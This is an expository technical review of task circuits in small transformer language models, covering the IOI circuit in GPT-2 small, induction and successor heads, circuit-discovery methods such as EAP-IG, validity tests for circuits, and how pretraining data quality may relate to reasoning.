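# Task circuits in small language models and the effect of pretraining data quality on reasoning

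## What task circuits, small models and data quality are

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A task circuit is a small part of such a network that reproduces most of its behaviour on one defined task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. The search for task circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of this search has used small models, which are easier to analyse. Researchers do not yet know whether models with fewer than about a billion parameters form such circuits through ordinary training, or whether models of similar size from different developers form the same ones. They also do not know how much the quality of the training text determines a model's later ability to reason. Ordinary training supplies little besides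 text, so a model's circuits must come from that text, the network's design and its random starting weights.

### Next-token training and the parts of a transformer

Pretraining begins with random weights and a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the network outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. An optimiser changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

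Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and writes by adding something to it. The state after layer n is therefore a plain sum,

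h(n) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], with k running from 1 to n,

where h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are the outputs of layer k's attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron. Circuit research leans heavily on this additive structure. An experimenter can delete or swap one term and let the rest of the network run on as usual.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier one, gives more weight to the positions whose keys match, and adds a transformed copy of their information to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head computes which positions to attend to separately from what to copy. MLP layers work within a single position. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden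 Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer then combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

A parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in a model, and it can mislead when the model is small. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of models for studying training. The smallest model in the original release is named for its 70 million parameters, but only 18.9 million of them are in the layers. The other 51 million or so are in the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, about three quarters of the parameters are in the layers. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the count without embedding tables for most analyses, although model names almost always give the total. "Small language model" has no settled meaning. The cut-off here is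 about one billion parameters in total, which matters because a good deal of the relevant evidence comes from models of one to eight billion.

### The "John and Mary" task and what counts as its circuit

The standard example of a circuit task is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The rule is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To follow it, the network has to carry information from several places in the sentence to the last position.

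A task also needs a graded measure of success. For IOI, this is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The two figures need not conflict, because the 99.3% compares only the two names and would include any sentences where a third word scored higher than both.

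A transformer's computation forms a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, require it to be the smallest one that still accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), for example, has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Such a circuit covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes it from the circuits that other methods trace for a single prompt, which may differ a lot from one prompt to the next.

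Researchers can find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with an average. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, probably because later components depend on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names in place of the repeated pair. These averages keep the information that such sentences share, such as the fact that a head is passing on a name, and remove what varies, such as which name it is.

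Activation patching is a more pointed version. The experimenter runs the model on a second sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and saves the output of one head. The experimenter then runs the original sentence with that saved output in place of the head's own. The effect of the head is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the head's output replaced),

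where M is the logit difference. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head carried information that the answer depends on. If nothing happens, either the head is irrelevant or something else in the network does the same job, and the experiment by itself cannot tell which.

To measure faithfulness, the experimenter leaves the proposed circuit alone, replaces everything outside it, and measures what share of the model's performance survives. In Wang and colleagues' test, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87%. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80%. These percentages are not quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues replaced only attention heads and left every MLP layer running, while Tigges and colleagues count MLP layers as parts of the circuit. The replacement values also differ. Barez and colleagues call this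 measure "sufficiency" and reserve "faithful" for circuits that are also necessary, meaning that performance drops when an experimenter removes the circuit and leaves the rest.

### Induction heads

IOI is a narrow task. The best-known mechanism of a more general kind is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. After A B … A, it raises the probability of B. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

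This takes two heads in different layers. When A B first appears in the text, the earlier head copies into the stream at B's position the information that A came just before. When A appears again, the later head attends to the position with that information and copies B to the output. One layer of attention is not enough because the later head uses the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs but never in one-layer ones.

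*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out the possibility that the model has memorised a common phrase. Because the definition covers only behaviour, a head in a larger model can meet it without anyone having shown that the two-step mechanism produces that behaviour. Olsson and colleagues link these heads to in-context learning, the tendency of a model to predict later tokens in a passage better than early ones because it has more context. They acknowledge that their evidence for this link is causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

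### Training without a targeted signal

For the study of circuits, ordinary pretraining means next-token prediction on general text, with no IOI sentences written into the corpus to teach the task and no penalty added to make the network easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe one such penalty that limits how many weights can be nonzero, and another that pushes each head to attend to only a few tokens. The first yields much smaller circuits, which is useful, but it is a poor guide to what a network does when trained without that limit.

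The condition doesn't restrict what the text contains. Novels and news stories often describe one person giving something to another, so a network has presumably been trained on many examples of the IOI pattern before anyone tests for it.

Some cases are less clear. Biderman and colleagues gave the Pythia models separate tables for input and output tokens, partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier. This architectural choice does not push training toward a readable circuit. Alibaba's Qwen models are harder to classify. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), their developers mixed instruction data for many tasks into pretraining, as they had for earlier Qwen models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also describes mathematics and code corpora and synthetic text that larger Qwen models generated. None of this data targets IOI, so an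 IOI circuit in a Qwen model would still be untargeted, but the same could not be said of an arithmetic circuit.

### The main model families

A model family is a set of models in several sizes that share a design and a training recipe. Most of the evidence comes from six such families.

| Family | Maker | Sizes (parameters) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Web pages; OpenAI released the weights but not the text |
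| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion, plus later 14- and 31-million models | Public, including the order in which each model received it |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | About 1 billion to 32 billion | Public |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5 billion to 72 billion | Private; a technical report outlines it |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6 billion to 235 billion | Private; a technical report outlines it |
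| SmolLM2 | Hugging Face | 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion | Largely public |

Pythia comes closest to a controlled experiment. Its models were trained on the same text in the same order, and each of the 16 in the original release has 154 checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) describes the text, called the Pile, as an English collection from 22 sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv and web pages. The smallest official OLMo models are roughly at the cut-off for "small", but the recipe is public, and Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* to train versions with 30 million to 3 billion parameters.

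Even within a family, models of different sizes may be trained on different data. Qwen2's half-billion-parameter model was trained on a 12-trillion-token dataset, while the larger dense models used a 7-trillion-token one, so differences between small and large Qwen2 models may reflect training data as well as size. Architecture also varies between families. Qwen2.5, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values.

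### Three things called data quality

Writers on pretraining use "data quality" to describe largely unrelated changes to the training data. One is filtering, which removes documents that a rule or classifier scores as poor, such as spam, garbled text, or pages of little educational value. Filtering is usually combined with deduplication, which removes near-identical copies.

In an early test of deduplication, Biderman and colleagues trained one full set of Pythia models on the Pile and a second set on a deduplicated copy, which shrank the corpus from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. Contrary to most earlier findings, they found no clear benefit for language modelling at any size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and they suggest that the Pile may have been unusually good to begin with. The comparison is imperfect because the second set had to go through its smaller corpus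 about one and a half times to reach the same number of training tokens. The experiment therefore removed one kind of repetition and added another, though Biderman and colleagues saw no sign that the second pass hurt.

Developers can also change the mixture of sources, meaning how much of the total comes from encyclopedias, forums, textbooks or code, without altering any document. Qwen2.5's developers used an earlier Qwen model to sort text by domain and rebalance the mixture.

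The remaining sense of data quality concerns the structure of the text, regardless of its source or how well it is written. Repetition is the simplest example. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites 2022 experiments in which in-context learning depended on burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters instead of evenly across a text, and on a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Burstiness makes induction heads useful because copying from context lowers the loss only when something that has just appeared, such as a name, is likely to appear again soon. Worked steps may matter for a similar reason. A page that sets out each line of a calculation gives the model every intermediate result to predict, whereas a page with only the question and the answer requires the model to do the whole calculation at once.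 Program code also has explicit steps, along with variables whose values change from line to line.

In practice these things change together. A filter that favours educational pages will also raise the share of science and mathematics and keep more worked examples. Qwen2.5 had better filtering than Qwen2, a new domain balance, more synthetic mathematics and code, and a corpus of 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, takes the strong benchmark results of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a sign of how much data quality matters. That may be right, but so much changed at once that the results cannot show which change was responsible, or whether it was simply the larger amount of data. The model is also far too large to count as small.

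### Three things called reasoning

The term "reasoning" is just as loose. It can refer to multi-step mathematics, where the answer depends on a chain of intermediate results, as in a word problem about prices and change. It can also refer to state tracking, which means following a situation as it changes and requires almost no knowledge of the world. For example, a coin is under the red cup, someone swaps the red cup with the blue one and then the blue with the green, and the model must work out where the coin is now.

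Most published scores come from benchmark questions, which mix inference with knowledge. To answer whether a steel nail would float in a glass of water, a model needs a fact about steel and a short inference, and it is unclear from a wrong answer which was missing. Researchers do not agree on how to label such tests. Singh and colleagues classify CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene) and StrategyQA as reasoning, but ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) as question answering. If a new corpus contains more science text, a model's ARC score can rise without any improvement in its inference. The risk of mistaking this for better reasoning is greatest when a study reports only an average over many benchmarks.

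IOI fits none of these categories well. It resembles state tracking in that the model must detect who has already been mentioned twice, but it requires only a single prediction and no chain of changes. A clean IOI circuit in a small model is therefore no evidence that the model can do word problems, and any argument from circuits to reasoning needs separate evidence that the two are connected.

### The loss law

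Studies that compare corpora or model sizes often start from a formula for how loss falls as training grows:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this form in 2022.

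Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to their models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, with N and D in billions. They used the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions instead of the loss on general text. For HellaSwag, α was 0.39 and β was 0.47, so doubling the model cuts the size penalty by about 24% and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 28%. For CommonsenseQA, β was only 0.09, so doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 6%. Some fits are less reliable than others. The α for StrategyQA was exactly 2.0000, which looks more like the edge of the permitted range than a measurement. Predictions for a model size left out of the fit missed by 5% on HellaSwag and by 24% on SciQ, a set of science questions.

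Unless a study adds a term for data quality, the law treats all tokens alike, and a better corpus can only show up as a lower floor, a smaller B or a larger β. For small models, it also matters whether N includes embedding parameters. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model has nearly four times as many parameters when they are included.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving their models retrieved passages to read alongside each question. The smaller models gained more when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but the larger models generally gained more in accuracy on the multiple-choice tests, where the correct answer also has to score higher than the other options.

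## Circuits found by intervening on trained small models

Most of the evidence that small models form task circuits comes from ablation and patching experiments on trained models. The most detailed early results came from GPT-2 small and remain the reference point for later work, although the methods have changed a good deal.

### How a circuit search works

A search starts with a task, a metric and a pair of prompts. For IOI, the clean prompt is the John and Mary sentence, and the metric M is the logit difference. The corrupted prompt needs the same number of tokens as the clean one, so every position has a counterpart. It should differ only in the information the researcher wants to trace.

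The choice of corruption affects which components look important. If the second clause begins with "Mary" instead of "John", the right answer flips and M becomes negative. A head that only detects that some name is repeated behaves the same way on both prompts, so it will look irrelevant. If the second clause begins with an unrelated name, no name is repeated and the same head will look important.

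The next step is to score the edges between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately, and patching them one at a time would take 32,491 runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from the gradient of the metric, which is how fast M changes as a component's input changes:

score(u → v) = (u_corrupt − u_clean) · ∂M/∂v

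Here u_clean and u_corrupt are the outputs of component u on the two prompts, and ∂M/∂v is the gradient at the input of component v. Scoring every edge takes only one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

The estimate can fail badly where the gradient is flat. Suppose a head already puts 99% of its attention on one token. A tiny change to its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the whole input would send the attention somewhere else. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

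score(u → v) = (u_corrupt − u_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂v at point k, with k running from 1 to m

Point k is an artificial input whose token vectors lie a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. This takes m backward passes instead of one, but still far less compute than exact patching.

The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores, keeps the top few, and runs the model with every other edge carrying its corrupted value. If performance falls below a chosen threshold, the researcher restores more edges. The circuit is the smallest set of edges that meets the threshold.

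Suppose the full model's logit difference is +3, and it falls to −3 when every edge carries its corrupted value. With only the circuit's edges left clean, it is +1.8. Then

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full − corrupted) = (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the distance between the corrupted run and the full model, which is the threshold Tigges and colleagues use. Without the corrupted baseline, it would score 1.8/3, or 60%. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% for IOI this way, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit push the full model toward the wrong answer.

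### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, before these automated scores existed. They used path patching, which swaps a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen destination and holds the other attention heads at their clean values. They first looked for heads that directly affected the final logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on back toward the input. They found 26 heads, which fall into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

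| Class | Heads | Role in the John and Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one and supply a similar signal |
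| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly contribute little until the name movers are gone |

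The "S" stands for the subject, here John. In the main route, early heads detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

Wang and colleagues checked these roles separately from the path patching. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed name vectors directly through each head's output weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

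They also asked what the S-inhibition heads write. It could be the identity of the repeated name, or its position in the sentence. The researchers built sentences in which one of these signals was wrong while the other was right, and patched the S-inhibition outputs from them into normal runs. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where position is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and name is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or reversed name. So the model relies mainly on where the repeated name first occurred and less on which name it was. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, and the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

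Ten of the 26 heads don't fit this simple account. Two make the right answer less likely, perhaps because lower confidence reduces the penalty for wrong answers. The other eight are backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to cope with missing components through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

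The account also explains little about the MLP layers, since it covers only how attention moves information. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

Later work has confirmed the core of the circuit. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applied patching to the public GPT-2 small weights with a different set of prompts and found the same three name movers on top, with head 10.7 again having the opposite effect. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the same kinds of component in GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. The larger model's single active negative head attended only to the second mention of the subject and specifically lowered the score of the wrong name, whereas the negative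 heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of whichever name they attend to. It is a separate question how far the circuit carries over to other model families and whether it holds up under stricter tests.

### Reuse in a second task

If every task had its own set of heads, a catalogue of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model. Merullo and colleagues tested whether tasks share heads, using a task called Colored Objects. The prompt gives a worked example, then a question in the same format that lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

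Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy an answer from earlier in the prompt. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these, which steer the copying heads. IOI uses inhibition heads to steer them away from the wrong name, while Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads to steer them toward the right colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left it at 49.9%.

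The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they did not help because they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit work as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is a proof of concept, since the model did not learn the adjustment itself. It is still good evidence that the inhibition and copying heads form a general mechanism for choosing among items in the context, and that the model learned this mechanism in ordinary training but did not use it effectively in Colored Objects.

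The overlap figure depends on the 2% cut-off, and the two tasks were chosen because their underlying structure looked similar. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads or behaviours with its IOI circuit.

### Years, sequences and verb agreement

Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that circuit in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Attention heads bring the starting year to the last position, and the final MLP layers raise the probability of the larger numbers. The mechanism relies mainly on MLPs, which makes it quite unlike the one for IOI. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) repeated the task on three models of about a billion parameters or more, and all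 three gave a valid year 99.6% of the time. Removing the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the starting year cut this rate by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B but barely changed it in the other two models.

Successor heads increment items in an ordered series, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "three" to "four". Gould, Ong, Ogden and Conmy described them in 2023 and found them in several model families, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also found that the heads use features shared by numbers with the same last digit, which suggests one mechanism for many series instead of a separate memorised list for each. These findings are among the better evidence that very small models from different developers learn the same kind of component. The heads' attention patterns may vary more than their function. A successor head should attend mostly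 to the current item, but in Pythia 1B, Xu's top-ranked candidate put 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the current one.

An attention head can do several jobs at once, so some researchers build circuits from smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used these features to trace how Pythia-70M handles subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The boys near the car". About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. If the features describe what the model uses reasonably well, even a model this small has a fairly compact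 mechanism for agreement.

Later results cast some doubt on that condition. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations during IOI and found 15 features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for its name by about 0.7 logits, but with all 15 removed the model still chose the correct name on 98% of prompts. The more selective features also tended to have weaker effects. A feature with a readable label is worth testing, but the test may well show that it has little effect. More recent tools often build their graphs from transcoders, which approximate the computation of an MLP layer and give more accurate edges.

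### Does GPT-2 small solve IOI?

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task, although all the work on the model's IOI circuit assumes that it can. In that paper, "GPT-2 124M" gives the right name as its top prediction on 13% of prompts and scores the right name above the wrong one on 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

Differences in the metric cannot explain this, because Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is also the share of prompts on which the right name outscores the wrong one. The 13% alone would be less puzzling, since a third word can outscore both names, and Wang and colleagues found that the right name had an average probability of only 49%.

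The prompts do not look like the cause either. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with 100 names, and Xu used one template with 42 names, but Xu's template is almost the same as one of theirs. Munigety used practically the same wording with GPT-2 small's public weights, and the model preferred the right name on every prompt, with an average logit difference of 3.73.

Tokenisation could account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues used only names that are a single token for GPT-2. Xu checked that every word was a single token for the three larger models, but does not mention doing so for GPT-2. If GPT-2's tokeniser split a name, comparing the scores of two names would be less meaningful. However, common English first names are rarely split, and for 99% to fall to 57%, GPT-2 would have to guess at random on about 86% of the prompts.

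The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The June paper does not specify which weights it used, but Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), also lists a "GPT-2 124M". That model has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on FineWeb-10B, a collection of web text, and is not the one OpenAI released. If the June paper used the same weights, there is no conflict with Wang and colleagues, and the statement that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI is wrong about OpenAI's model.

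It would also make the 57% more interesting, because two networks of the same size and design would differ almost completely on IOI after different training. The FineWeb model has working induction heads. When Xu removed six heads, three of them induction heads, accuracy at continuing patterns of random tokens fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing other heads from the same layers left it at 10.6%. Induction heads would then not be enough for IOI, even though the IOI circuit uses them. However, the two models differed in both training text and training run, so the comparison could not show that the text was responsible.

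The remaining figure, the 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, depends heavily on one phrase. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255 (92.5% accuracy). The failures coincided with a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys". Switching that feature off did not help (accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%), so the coincidence is not good evidence that the model confused two meanings of the word. Nobody has explained the effect. Comparisons of IOI scores between models should at least use matching lists of objects.

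### How close these tasks come to reasoning

The IOI circuit detects a repeated name and does not work out who is giving something to whom. Wang and colleagues tested prompts with an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The addition has no bearing on who receives the drink, but it made both names occur twice, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability on 23% of prompts. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. These results suggest a weaker description than the one in the paper's conference abstract, which calls IOI a task "that requires logical reasoning".

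In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small networks directly on a symbolic version of IOI, and a single layer with two attention heads reached perfect accuracy. This does not mean that GPT-2 small's other heads are superfluous, because a network that also has to model English faces a harder problem. Comparing two years is closer to mathematics than IOI is, and naming the next item in a series is closer to counting, but all three tasks require predicting only one token.

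Circuit work on arithmetic goes somewhat further, although the detailed studies mostly use larger models. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the smallest just above this report's cut-off. They presented the same calculation to the models as a symbolic expression, a word problem and a line of Python code. To find the neurons responsible, they used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidates in each layer, then tested each one with exact patching.

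The same small group of neurons mattered in all three formats. Earlier work had described such neurons as a "bag of heuristics", because each responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range or with a certain remainder, and many of them together produce the answer. This differs from the addition procedure taught at school. Naganna and colleagues then took cases that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures.

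They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. This is plausible, but the copied activations come from late layers, where a simple classifier can already read off the answer, so the transfer may partly be inserting a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The analysis also leaves out attention and the earlier layers, so it covers the calculation but not how the model turns a word problem into one. Each problem has only one operation, whereas the word problems in reasoning benchmarks usually need several, with each result feeding into the next.

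The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) compares methods of finding circuits, and its models under a billion parameters include Qwen2.5-0.5B. It tests that model on IOI and on a simple multiple-choice task, in which the model must output the letter of the right option. Its arithmetic task uses only an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The IOI results show that circuit methods can be applied to a modern half-billion-parameter model, not only to GPT-2. It is harder to attribute the model's multiple-choice ability to ordinary training, because the instruction data in Qwen's pretraining may well have contained questions in the same format.

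## Tests of whether a discovered circuit explains the task

A circuit search ranks a model's edges and keeps the top ones, so it nearly always returns a circuit, whether or not the model has a distinct mechanism for the task. Even high faithfulness isn't enough to show that it has one, because a circuit can score well on a dataset that mixes tasks the model handles differently. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrates this by mixing addition with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. A search on a half-and-half mixture still returned a single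 circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 70% of its edges belonged to only one of the two separate circuits.

### Five further tests

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Finds a circuit for each example and counts how many components recur | The circuit for the whole dataset is an average that describes few individual examples well |
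| Transfer | Runs the circuit from one version of the task on another version | The circuit covers only one format, or the model has more than one mechanism |
| Specificity | Removes the circuit and compares the harm to its own task with the harm to others | The components are general machinery that most tasks need |
| Stability | Repeats the search on a fresh sample of the same kind of data | Some of the circuit's edges are accidents of the sample or the search |
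| Margin over matched-random components | Removes equally many random components of the same kind | The harm comes from losing that much of the network, whichever parts they are |

The last test is needed because almost any large ablation does damage. Suppose that removing a circuit of 20 heads cuts accuracy from 90% to 30%. This is impressive if removing 20 other heads leaves accuracy at 85%, but not if it leaves it at 35%. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the comparison into their measure:

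necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

The circuit in the example would score 0.61 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. A good control has the same numbers of attention heads and MLP layers as the circuit, since removing a whole MLP layer usually does more harm than removing one head. Ideally, these components also come from the same layers as the circuit's, because damage to an early layer affects everything after it. Li and Subramani match the type of component but not the layer.

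### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3-4B. They also used OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.2 billion parameters, but only to follow circuits through training. So none of their results comes from a small model in the sense used here.

The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples. They then removed this circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. To check that the results did not depend on one scoring method, they used both EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces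 the ordinary gradient with one that follows special rules for passing credit back through the layers.

The circuits were consistent across examples, with the task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under relevance patching. The margin over random components was less secure, with necessity averaging 0.56 for EAP-IG and only 0.11 for relevance patching. The EAP-IG figure is also questionable because MLP layers made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, which have only 26 such layers each. A circuit of about 20 components would use most of these, so the random control could hardly have included as many MLP layers.

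The circuits failed the test of specificity. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits failed because they overlap. Li and Subramani measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads was an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on the first token regardless of content.

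Li and Subramani also built circuits from individual MLP neurons, and the pattern reversed. These circuits were specific, with a gap of 29.4 points under EAP-IG, but the neurons that recurred across examples covered a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit. The exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 that attention heads perform most of the computation in that task. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

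These results weaken the argument that the 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits in GPT-2 medium shows a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can share components simply because every task needs them. Merullo and colleagues' adjustment of the inhibition heads is better evidence, because the gain in accuracy would be hard to explain if these heads only did something that every task needs.

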